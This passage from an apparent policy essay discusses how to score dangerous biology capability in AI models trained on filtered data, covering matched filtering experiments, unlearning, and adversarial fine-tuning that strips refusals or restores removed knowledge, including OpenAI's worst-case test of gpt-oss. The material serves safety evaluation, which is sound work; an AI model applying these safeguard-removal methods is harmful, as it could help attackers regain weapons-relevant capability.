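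The practical objections are more serious. Nobody has the model T(D), so the company must estimate its score, for example by training small pairs of models with and without the filter and extrapolating. If the estimate in the example were 72 give or take 15, the company could not tell whether the threshold had been crossed. Even if the 72 were exact, it would be the score of a model that nobody has and therefore nobody can steal.

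The remaining premise is that the filter is a mitigation. A virology filter clearly looks like one, but developers make thousands of choices about data, and the counterfactual score is undefined until someone decides which of those choices to undo.

### Scoring what an attacker could get

The attacker-reachable definition rests on the assumption that risk depends on what people can obtain, not on what the developer's test version scored or what an untrained model would have scored. It also rests on the assumptions that attackers can alter or extend a model, and that testers can imitate them well enough to learn something.

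The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, takes this approach to published weights. Developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, instead of the model as released. The framework sorts potential attackers into four groups, which could serve as budgets:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools;
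- skilled developers, who have a single machine's worth of computing power and public fine-tuning tools;
- professional teams, who can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it;
- well-resourced actors, with expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

The relevant budget for an open-weight model is that of the strongest group likely to share its work, rather than that of the most common group. A professional team may strip the safeguards and post the result, and an ordinary user can then download it.

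One advantage of this definition is that it treats all safeguards alike. The Frontier Model Forum's reason for testing without refusals is that attackers can bypass them fairly easily. The attacker-reachable score extends that reasoning to filters. A safeguard counts for more the more resources it takes to undo, so a filter that can be reversed for a few dollars counts for almost nothing, while one that takes a national laboratory to reverse counts for a great deal.

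But somebody has to choose the attacker's budget, and that choice can determine the result. When Roland and colleagues tested how well their models resisted retraining, they gave the attacker 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, whatever the model's size. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that much more data or computing power would partly restore the missing capability even in filtered models. An attacker with enough resources to pretrain a frontier model from scratch does not need the model under test, so the score would no longer depend on it. The budget should be well below that level, and testers should also check what the same attacker could do without the model. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend a comparison of this kind, with existing tools and proprietary models as the baseline.

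Testers can't try every attack within the attacker's budget either. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and kept the most successful result, which is a small-scale version of the maximum in the formula. The best attack that testers find therefore gives a lower bound on the attacker-reachable score. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the choice of attacks for a worst-case test as an open question. It also describes as unclear how much the need to obtain training data limits attackers. This is especially important for a filtered model, because the attacker has to supply the data the developer left out. Few developers have gathered evidence on these questions. According to the same paper, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from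 adversarial fine-tuning before release.

A more basic objection is that the attacker-reachable score isn't "pre-mitigation" in any ordinary sense. It already reflects how hard the filter is to reverse, and the difficulty of defeating a safeguard is normally part of judging residual risk. In the example, the filter accounts for the drop from 72 to 63, so a company that compares 63 with its threshold has assessed one safeguard before the official assessment of safeguards begins. Someone who cares mainly about attackers may find this harmless or even desirable, but the company should then say that the score includes the filter's effect and avoid counting the same nine points again later.

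There is a further dispute over whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or adds one, and it affects which operations belong in the budget.

### When a data choice is a safeguard

To compute a counterfactual score, the company must know which choices to undo. Three tests could identify them. Under the purpose test, a choice counts if the developer made it to lower the risk. Under the separability test, it counts if one can describe a training run that lacks the choice but is otherwise the same. Under the reversibility test, it counts if someone can easily undo it once the model exists.

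Risk managers already use something like the purpose test. NIST's *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines inherent risk as the risk to an organisation without "direct or focused actions by management" to alter its severity. A virology filter is a focused action against a particular risk, but most decisions about training data don't target one. For instance, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model pretrained on 23.8 trillion curated tokens, with special procedures to preserve valuable text on science, mathematics and code. Those procedures affect how much biology a model learns, but the company presents them as a way to improve the model.

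Suppose one company uses a cruder quality filter that prefers text resembling well-written web pages, and it discards virology papers because they are full of tables and abbreviations. A second company removes the same papers for safety. If everything else is equal, the two models are identical and equally dangerous. Under the purpose test, however, only the safety filter is undone, so the second company's model gets a counterfactual score of 72 while the first company's gets 48.

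This result gives companies a motive to describe safety filters as quality filters. But a filter's design usually shows its purpose. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, drew their list of blocked terms from documents on weapons-adjacent biology, so theirs is clearly not a general quality filter. An auditor could examine what a filter was built to catch instead of relying on the company's account of its motives.

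Purpose alone is not enough to make a choice a safeguard. Suppose a developer keeps its model at one billion parameters purely out of concern about biological weapons, because small models tend to know less virology than large ones. By the purpose test, the model's size is a safeguard, and its pre-mitigation score is that of a larger model, but the test doesn't specify how much larger. The choice fails the separability test because a model with a trillion parameters would also be better at mathematics, programming and everything else, so no version of this model differs only in lacking the safeguard.

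A counterfactual score is also poorly defined for data that a developer never collected. For example, a company might have decided not to license a publisher's archive of virology journals. To compute the score, someone would have to choose which journals the company might have licensed and how many years of them, so the result would reflect that choice more than the model's capability.

A safety filter does much better because the developer can put the deleted documents back, but the separation is still imperfect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted tokens often sit in otherwise benign documents, so a filter that deletes whole documents also deletes good material. The model trained on D would therefore know more virology, and probably more ordinary biology, than the filtered model. Filtering individual tokens would make the two models more similar.

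Unlearning counts as a mitigation under all three tests. The developer does it to lower risk, a copy saved beforehand preserves the model without unlearning, and a little fine-tuning can often reverse it.

With removable modules, as in the work by Roland and colleagues, how easily the safeguard can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it. A test on children's stories measured each model by the share of a normal training run that would produce the same performance. With the module for a topic switched on, the model reached 0.99 for that topic. For a withheld topic it reached 0.61, against 0.65 for a model trained on filtered data. The developer can reverse the safeguard at once. A thief with only the stripped-down weights has to retrain the model, which is about as hard as retraining a filtered model, but a thief who copies the complete network gets the modules too.

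The developer can get a rough counterfactual score by testing the same network with the virology module on. Modules may also depend less on perfect labels than filtering does. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a result in which a related method still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, a situation in which filtering fails.

The most awkward case is distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". Developers often do this to get a cheaper model, so it isn't necessarily a safeguard. If the teacher learned from unfiltered data and still answers virology questions, the student may learn virology from it, even if the developer carefully filtered the student's own training documents. An as-trained test would detect at least some of this transferred knowledge.

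Lee and colleagues used distillation as a safeguard by applying unlearning to a teacher and then training a student from random weights to copy it. The student resisted relearning far better than the unlearned teacher did, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. A student of the same size, distilled from the teacher before unlearning, gives a better counterfactual score than the original teacher does. Using the original teacher's score is more reasonable in their experiment, where teacher and student had the same architecture. Commercial students are usually smaller than their teachers, so part of the difference in scores would come from size.

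In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI states that models distilled from one that stayed below the high threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The footnote doesn't cover models distilled from one that crossed that threshold.

A variant by Lee and colleagues removes any sharp line between altering an old model and training a new one. They damage the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repair the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

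(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise,

where β sets the strength of the noise and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 nothing has changed. With α and β both at 1, the old model has gone and the developer is starting again from random weights. In between, more damage costs more computing power to repair and makes the lost capability harder to restore. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

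Reversibility should not determine whether something is a safeguard. If it did, this technique would be a safeguard at low α and stop being one as α rose, because it was working better. Reversibility is a good measure of how much protection a safeguard gives, and the attacker-reachable score already captures it.

| Choice | Made to lower the risk? | Can one describe the same run without it? | Can someone cheaply undo it? |
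|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter on virology | Yes | Yes, nearly | Depends on the attacker |
| Quality filter that drops virology | No | Yes, nearly | Depends on the attacker |
| Data never collected | Usually not | No | Depends on the attacker |
| Small model | Usually not | No | No |
| Unlearning after training | Yes | Yes, from the saved copy | Often |
| Removable module | Yes | Yes, by switching it on | The developer can |
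| Distillation after unlearning the teacher | Yes | Yes, with the original teacher | Much harder than plain unlearning |
| Plain distillation to save money | No | Not clearly | No |

Purpose and separability together classify these cases fairly well. The safety filter, unlearning, the removable module and distillation from an unlearned teacher all count as safeguards, but the quality filter does not. This is the least satisfying result, because the quality filter may have exactly the same effect on the model as a safety filter. A regulator who cared only about effects could drop the purpose test, but would then have to ask for a counterfactual score for every quality filter in the pipeline.

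### The missing baseline

Critics of the counterfactual score can also argue that no safeguard-free model has ever existed. Developers routinely remove duplicates, spam and illegal material, and each step changes what the model learns. If "pre-mitigation" means before any of these steps, nobody could specify the training data, let alone train a model on them.

Auditors and risk managers have argued for years about a similar baseline, called inherent risk. In auditing, it is the chance that an item in a company's accounts is seriously wrong, judged "before consideration of any related controls", in the words of Singapore's auditing standard, ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021). Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks will miss the error.

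Auditors seem to find it difficult to separate inherent risk from controls. Miller, Cipriano and Ramsay (2012), in *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?*, surveyed and interviewed a small sample of practising auditors and found that they appeared to assume that some controls were working when they rated inherent risk. If this habit is common, auditors will underestimate the risk of error and check too little. A company that uses a filtered model's score as its pre-mitigation score could likewise underestimate risk and check too little.

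The auditing profession kept the concept of inherent risk but tightened the procedure for assessing it. The international standard now requires auditors to assess inherent risk and control risk separately, according to the IAASB's *First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022). The standard also introduced a spectrum from lower to higher inherent risk, to help auditors judge how likely and how large a misstatement might be.

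IRMSA's *Inherent Risk*, an article published by South Africa's risk management institute, calls the usual practice of imagining a world without controls nonsense, and reports that the experts behind the ISO 31000 standard could not agree on a definition. Jones, who created a widely known method for quantifying risk, makes a milder form of the same criticism in *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, pointing out that every real organisation has always had some controls. Any figure for inherent risk is therefore unreliable, and so is any residual risk derived from it.

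Their proposed replacements resemble the options for a filtered model. Jones describes one that uses the current risk, with existing controls in place, which corresponds to the as-trained score. Another is to assume a specified bare minimum of controls. Jones's own solution is to assume the worst, which for a ransomware attack means a 100% chance of an attack within a year and the loss of the whole business. A cautious AI company could likewise assume that any strong model would have crossed the biology threshold without its filter. Jones notes that under this approach almost every scenario may end up with a loss equal to the value of the entire business. Similarly, every strong model would be placed above the threshold, and the test would no longer distinguish between them.

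The most useful suggestion is IRMSA's "gross risk", the level of risk if the main controls fail. Assessing it requires deciding which controls to imagine failing, rather than imagining a world without controls. The auditing standard contains a similar limit in the word "related". Applied to training data, this means that D can be the corpus the developer would have used without the virology filter but with every other step, instead of raw internet text. The missing-baseline objection therefore rules out "before all safeguards" as a definition, but not "before this safeguard".

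An AI developer can train one small model with the filter and another without it, whereas an auditor cannot rerun a company's year without its controls. The developer still has to choose some conventions, such as what replaces the deleted documents. O'Brien and colleagues replaced them with other documents and kept the two training runs equally long. If a developer instead trained the filtered model on less data, the difference between the two scores would include the effect of the shorter training. Anyone who publishes a counterfactual score should state which convention it follows.

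## How much capability filtering removes: experiments with matched models

To isolate a filter's effect, someone has to train a matched unfiltered model, which is the same as the filtered one except for the filter. Testers cannot find the filtered model's counterfactual score by examining that model, because nothing in it shows what it would have learned from the missing papers. They cannot use another company's unfiltered model either, because it will also differ in size, training data and method, and any of these could explain a gap in biology scores.

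In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that some developers, including OpenAI for its open-weight model gpt-oss, had reported filtering their data, but none had published a precise measure of how the filtering affected capabilities. Four research projects have measured this effect on much smaller language models. Their main results range from a one-third reduction to a 7,000-fold slowdown, largely because the projects measured different things.

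### The gap in test scores

Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models that they describe as medium-sized, without giving a parameter count. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. For the filter, they chose a small language model fine-tuned to recognise CBRN content. They tested the models on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

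The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points, so the filter lowered the score by 2.9 points. But a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing, and the team compared only the parts of the scores above that level:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which is a relative reduction of 33%.

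Correcting for guesses is sensible, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so small errors in the scores can noticeably change the estimated reduction. If the margins of 0.4 are independent standard errors, the reduction has a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points. The unfiltered model also showed little knowledge of the subject. A model that scored 85% without a filter and lost a third of its advantage over chance would still score 65%, far above either model in this experiment.

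The filter did not significantly lower the models' scores in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics scores varied more with the cutoff.

O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect in their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Both of their main filters used the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of documents, for the first 500 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. For the last 50 billion, the stricter filter kept using the blocklist alone, while the lighter one switched to the full two-stage filter.

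They also changed the test. WMDP's biology questions have a flaw: someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of them right. The team therefore made two versions. For the multiple-choice version, they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the "cloze" version, they showed the model only the question and measured how probable it found each answer, so that it could not compare the options. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that documents the released models, gives these scores:

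| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Lighter filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| No filter, then circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |

With the same correction for guessing, the lighter filter removed 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage on the multiple-choice version and 84% on the cloze version. Both figures compare the same two models, so the size of the counterfactual gap depends heavily on how testers ask the questions, even when the models are perfectly matched.

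The stricter filter did slightly worse than the lighter one on the multiple-choice version, although it removed more documents. The 1.4-point difference is probably noise, since the sampling error on 868 questions is about 1.6 points. The nine-point drop from the unfiltered model is much too large to be noise.

Filtering did little harm to other capabilities. The stricter filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the lighter one barely lowered it. The lighter filter's higher general average isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model, because it comes mostly from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

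One failed experiment suggests that the biology scores still partly reflected something other than knowledge. The team had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, then trained filtered models on the false versions, hoping to reduce their knowledge further. The models' biology scores often went up. The false papers should not have taught the models correct facts, so the researchers suspect that training on them made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

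WMDP also tests only factual knowledge, and making a weapon takes laboratory skill and planning too. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, reason at length, or use tools, all of which frontier models can do. The models' scores show that filtering removed facts, but not how much less useful a filtered frontier model would be to someone trying to build a weapon.

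### The gap in training compute

Very small models often do no better than guessing on a hard test, whether or not their training data was filtered. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* therefore relies mainly on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

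They compared deleting whole documents with filtering individual tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Medical tokens also appeared throughout the rest of the corpus, and only around 23% of all documents contained none. They tested two kinds of token filtering, "loss masking" and "removal". Loss masking kept medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

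They expressed the filter's effect as a compute slowdown, which they calculated in three steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against the compute used to train them.
2. Train a filtered model with compute C and record its loss on the same text.
3. Read off the plot how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach that loss, and divide C by the answer.

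For the largest model, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. If the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered one could have learned to predict medical text equally well in about one hour on the same hardware. Document filtering caused a slowdown of around 30-fold.

It is easy to mistake this number for the extra compute that the filtered model would need to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart. That number would be larger. On the team's plots, loss falls roughly as a power of compute, and it falls more slowly for filtered models:

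- unfiltered loss = A × C^(−α)
- filtered loss = B × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

If one sets the losses equal and solves for the slowdown s, the result is

s = (B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The exponent of C is positive because β is smaller than α, so the slowdown grows as models get bigger. A filtered model would need s^(α/β) times as much compute to match an unfiltered one. If β were three quarters of α, for example, a filtered model with a slowdown of 7,000 would need about 134,000 times as much compute. The slowdown and this compute multiple would be equal only if the lines were parallel.

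The lines probably diverge because the researchers gave larger models more text. Each larger unfiltered model had more medical writing to learn from, while its filtered counterpart had only what the classifier missed. The trend is encouraging for developers, but it might not continue. *Shaping capabilities* raises the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which a sufficiently capable model learns a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed.

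Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a 7,000-fold slowdown can correspond to a moderate difference in loss, and it does not mean the model is 7,000 times less capable. The team's other tests give a better idea of what the largest filtered models had lost. These models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking blamed "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". The document-filtered model correctly blamed contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria.

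These results depended on accurate labels and on filtering from early in training. The filter became much less effective when the researchers deliberately increased the label errors even slightly. Starting to filter 40% of the way through training made it around ten times less effective.

### Whether the gap survives an attack

A capability gap between filtered and unfiltered models protects people only if attackers can't easily close it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the weapons-adjacent documents they had used to build their blocklist. The fine-tuning covered the collection twice, for about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. All the models' scores rose, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one.

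Circuit breaking, the unlearning method they used for comparison, had looked better than filtering on the multiple-choice test, but it failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid it, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The researchers estimate that filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as long as earlier methods applied after training.

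The attack took little compute in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that data would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble than this relatively harmless substitute. Nobody yet knows how much such material an attacker would need. A better attack might have recovered more capability from the same documents.

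*Beyond Data Filtering* gives a rough idea, at a smaller scale, of how much data an attacker would need to restore a filtered capability. It trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with and without the articles classified as biology. Bringing the filtered model's loss on biology back to the unfiltered level took fine-tuning on 85 million tokens of biology, equal to well over half of the roughly 137 million tokens the filter had removed (3.7% of 3.7 billion). A model that had learned biology and then gone through unlearning needed only 13 million tokens.

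Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies a lot between studies. In *Shaping capabilities*, the largest document-filtered model took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as an unlearned model to match the unfiltered one, and the model trained with token removal took 13 times as many. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. If that trend continues, retraining a filtered frontier model would require much less training, relative to its original training, than retraining a small one.

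An attacker who can put the missing information in the prompt does not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, then tested each model with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

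Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist even when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The abstract always contains the answer, so the test assumes a perfect search. A real attacker would have to find the right paper first, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can do that can also read it without the model. The model could still help a novice who finds the paper but can't understand it.

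### Two versions from one training run

The main method in *Beyond Data Filtering* keeps biology text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network. The researchers reserve a few units in every layer for biology. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the connections of those units change. On some of the text that is clearly not biology, the researchers switch the reserved units off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved connections to zero, which removes most of what the model knew about biology.

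The method still works well when some labels are wrong, because unlabelled biology text still tends to change the reserved units most. The researchers tested this on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. An ordinary filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

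As with removable modules, a developer could test the network before removing anything and use the result as the counterfactual score. But this network is a poor match for a normally trained model, because biology is harder to learn when it is confined to a few units.

To measure the increase in difficulty, the researchers trained ordinary models at four sizes and converted each loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. The table gives this compute for biology as a share of the compute used to train the full unfiltered model.

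| Training method | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Default version of the method | 15% | 1% |
| Looser version, with more of the network shared | 70% | 12% |
| Ordinary filter on biology articles | No such model | 5% |

A developer who compared the default version before and after removal would see a 15-fold difference in compute, but the difference between an ordinary unfiltered model and the version after removal is about 100-fold. With the looser version, the two figures are closer, at 6-fold and 8-fold, but more biology stays in the model after removal. Testers could therefore treat the score before removal as a lower estimate of the score an unfiltered model would have had, at least for the settings in this experiment.

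The default version also reduced general knowledge by the equivalent of about 5% of training compute. The ordinary filters appeared to improve general knowledge by the equivalent of 10% to 15% of compute, because the researchers kept training runs equally long and the filtered models therefore trained more on other subjects. Part of any measured gap between matched models comes from the text that replaces the deleted text.

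These findings all come from models with at most 254 million parameters, which were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The topics were Spanish and biology from an encyclopaedia, rather than weapons. It is unknown whether the match would be any better in a frontier model.

### Estimating a counterpart that nobody has trained

A developer that has filtered a frontier model's pretraining data can estimate what the model would have scored without filtering, even if it will not pay for a second full training run. One way is to train several small models on unfiltered data, plot their loss on virology text against compute, and extrapolate to the frontier model's compute. The developer then has to convert the predicted loss into a test score, perhaps using older unfiltered models whose loss and scores it already knows.

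This method does not require small filtered models. The developer needs those to predict how well the filter will work before paying for the full run, but afterwards it can test the filtered frontier model itself. This matters because U-shaped scaling would make a forecast of the filter's effect inaccurate without changing the unfiltered line.

This is still a long extrapolation, because the models in *Shaping capabilities* spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute, and a frontier model uses far more than the largest of them. Converting loss to test scores is probably the weaker step. Below 1.8 billion parameters, even the unfiltered models in that study did too poorly on medical questions to show whether the filter made a difference. A developer can therefore measure the loss of small models precisely and still not know at what loss a model becomes useful to an attacker.

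A cheaper approach is to compare the filtered model with presumably unfiltered models of similar general ability, much as Meta compares a new model with its reference class. But the comparison models might also have been trained on filtered data, and general ability is only a rough guide to knowledge of one field.

Predicting a model's biology score from its general scores can give the wrong answer even within one family of models. EleutherAI published scores for its unfiltered model at two points: after the first 500 billion training tokens, and after the last 50 billion, which included a large share of scientific papers. Over that final stage, the model's average on the four general tests fell from 60.2% to 56.1%, while its multiple-choice biology score rose from 38.3% to 43.0%. Anyone who predicted biology from the general average would have expected a fall and been wrong by at least 4.7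 points, more than half the effect of the lighter filter. The MMLU score did rise over the same stage, so the prediction depends heavily on which general test is used.

The developer could also train a copy of the filtered model on the deleted documents, which it presumably still has. *Shaping capabilities* suggests that this would be reasonably efficient, and it would cost much less than starting again. The resulting score would probably underestimate pre-mitigation capability, since *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that models learn less from material added after pretraining than from the same material included throughout. Concentrating the virology papers at the end of training might raise the score, given how much the last 50 billion tokens raised EleutherAI's biology results.

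These estimates may not hold for other kinds of filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Hacking skill may also be harder to filter out than virology because it depends heavily on ordinary programming.

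A developer may not need an exact figure to decide whether the unfiltered model crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 60 and the three methods give estimates of 66, 72 and 80, all three put the model above it. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, only a larger matched run is likely to settle the question.

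## Restoring removed knowledge: eliciting a capability or adding one

When testers remove a model's refusals and its biology score rises, they have uncovered knowledge that was already in the weights. The score may also rise when they fine-tune a filtered model on the virology papers its developer removed from its training data, but then the testers may have supplied the knowledge. Counting everything a model can learn as its capability would make almost any model count as dangerous, because someone with enough papers and computing power could teach it virology. But if nothing taught counts, a developer could report a low score for published weights that anyone can retrain in an afternoon.

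Under the as-trained definition, testers may elicit a capability but not add one, so they need a way to tell the two apart. The attacker-reachable definition allows both, but whoever sets the attacker's budget still has to decide how much outside knowledge the attacker brings.

### Where elicitation ends

The training technique doesn't determine whether a capability is elicited or added. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning sometimes only amplifies what the base model could already do.

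Test scores don't settle whether fine-tuning elicited a capability or added one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden capability and a missing one can produce the same score before fine-tuning, and that both scores can improve with training. They consider the difference important for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden capability, while teaching a missing one takes more information and a more predictable amount of effort.

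The amount of data is an imperfect test of whether training elicited a capability or added one. A few dozen examples can undo refusal training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens without closing the gap. But a small amount of data can also add knowledge, since a single page can contain the one fact that a novice lacks.

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it learns from that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the "excess description length":

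EDL = Σ (loss on example i before learning from it − final loss on new examples)

Suppose models A and B both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and finish at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. Model A reaches 1 bit after ten examples, so it has absorbed about 10 × 2 = 20 bits. Model B improves steadily to the end, and its loss averages 1 bit above the final value, so it has absorbed about 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 bits. A before-and-after test would show the same improvement in both, although A's looks like elicitation and B's like teaching. But the count of bits absorbed depends on the training method, and a quick early gain may only mean that the model has learned the format of the answers.

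Another possible but unreliable rule compares the compute needed to restore the capability with the compute used for pretraining. If restoration takes a thousandth as much, pretraining seems to have supplied nearly everything the capability requires. This is partly true, since virology papers are useful only to a model that can already read and knows some biology. But the ratio also depends on the subject's share of the original data. If virology made up 0.5% of the corpus, teaching it from nothing might take only about 0.5% of the pretraining compute. A developer could also lower the ratio by pretraining for longer on poetry, which would not make the attacker's job any easier.

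A more natural rule is to check whether the attacker must already have the knowledge. An attacker can remove refusals without knowing any virology, but needs the deleted papers to fine-tune on them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stricter version of this idea. They fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the missing facts and test it on others that nobody could infer from them. If the model can now answer questions about those other facts, they must still have been in the weights. The attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tested on knowledge from pretraining, which suggests that these methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. The same attack should recover almost nothing from a model whose pretraining data was perfectly filtered.

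This rule works less well for search. An attacker who gives the model a web browser doesn't need to have the papers or even know which ones matter. "Having" knowledge is also ambiguous, because someone can download papers without understanding them.

The remaining rule is to check whether the same effort would improve other models equally. If a search tool adds seven points to a filtered model and seven points to a comparable model that attackers can already get, most of the gain is due to the tool. This comparison helps in judging how much harm a release would add, but it can't define a lasting property of the model because the result changes whenever someone publishes a better alternative. Stronger models also get more out of the same papers, and that extra gain comes partly from reasoning ability they already had.

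| What the tester does | Judged by amount of data | Judged by cost relative to pretraining | Judged by whether the attacker needs the knowledge | Judged by whether other models gain as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes refusals | Elicits | Elicits | Elicits | Elicits |
| Gives the model web search | Elicits | Elicits | Elicits | Mostly adds |
| Pastes a paper into the prompt | Elicits | Elicits | Adds | Mostly adds |
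| Fine-tunes on the deleted papers | Adds | Elicits | Adds | Mostly adds |

The rules are consistent with each other only on refusals. For everything else, testers can make "pre-mitigation capability" clearer by reporting what they supplied and the resources this took than by trying to decide whether the resulting capability was the model's own.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the models' pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the company also used only about half of several biology datasets. Before the release,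 they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to make the model comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0%. They also used it to make the model better at biology, by training it to browse the web and giving it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find.

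OpenAI compared the resulting model with human experts on several tests:

| Test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published procedures | 42% (median expert); 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
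| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The released version scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them, so the jump from zero to above expert level came largely from eliciting a capability the model already had.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high threshold for biology. gpt-oss did worse on every internal biology test except the multiple-choice one, where it scored one point higher. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI also tested two other open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one open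 model came close to gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had not fine-tuned the competitors and so probably underestimated their worst-case capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the high threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser. In cybersecurity, where the model had not refused and browsing rarely helped, fine-tuning barely raised the scores. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about refusals and search, but much less about restoring knowledge that the filter had removed. The researchers never trained the model on the filtered documents. They list this as a limitation and acknowledge that doing so could have raised the scores further.

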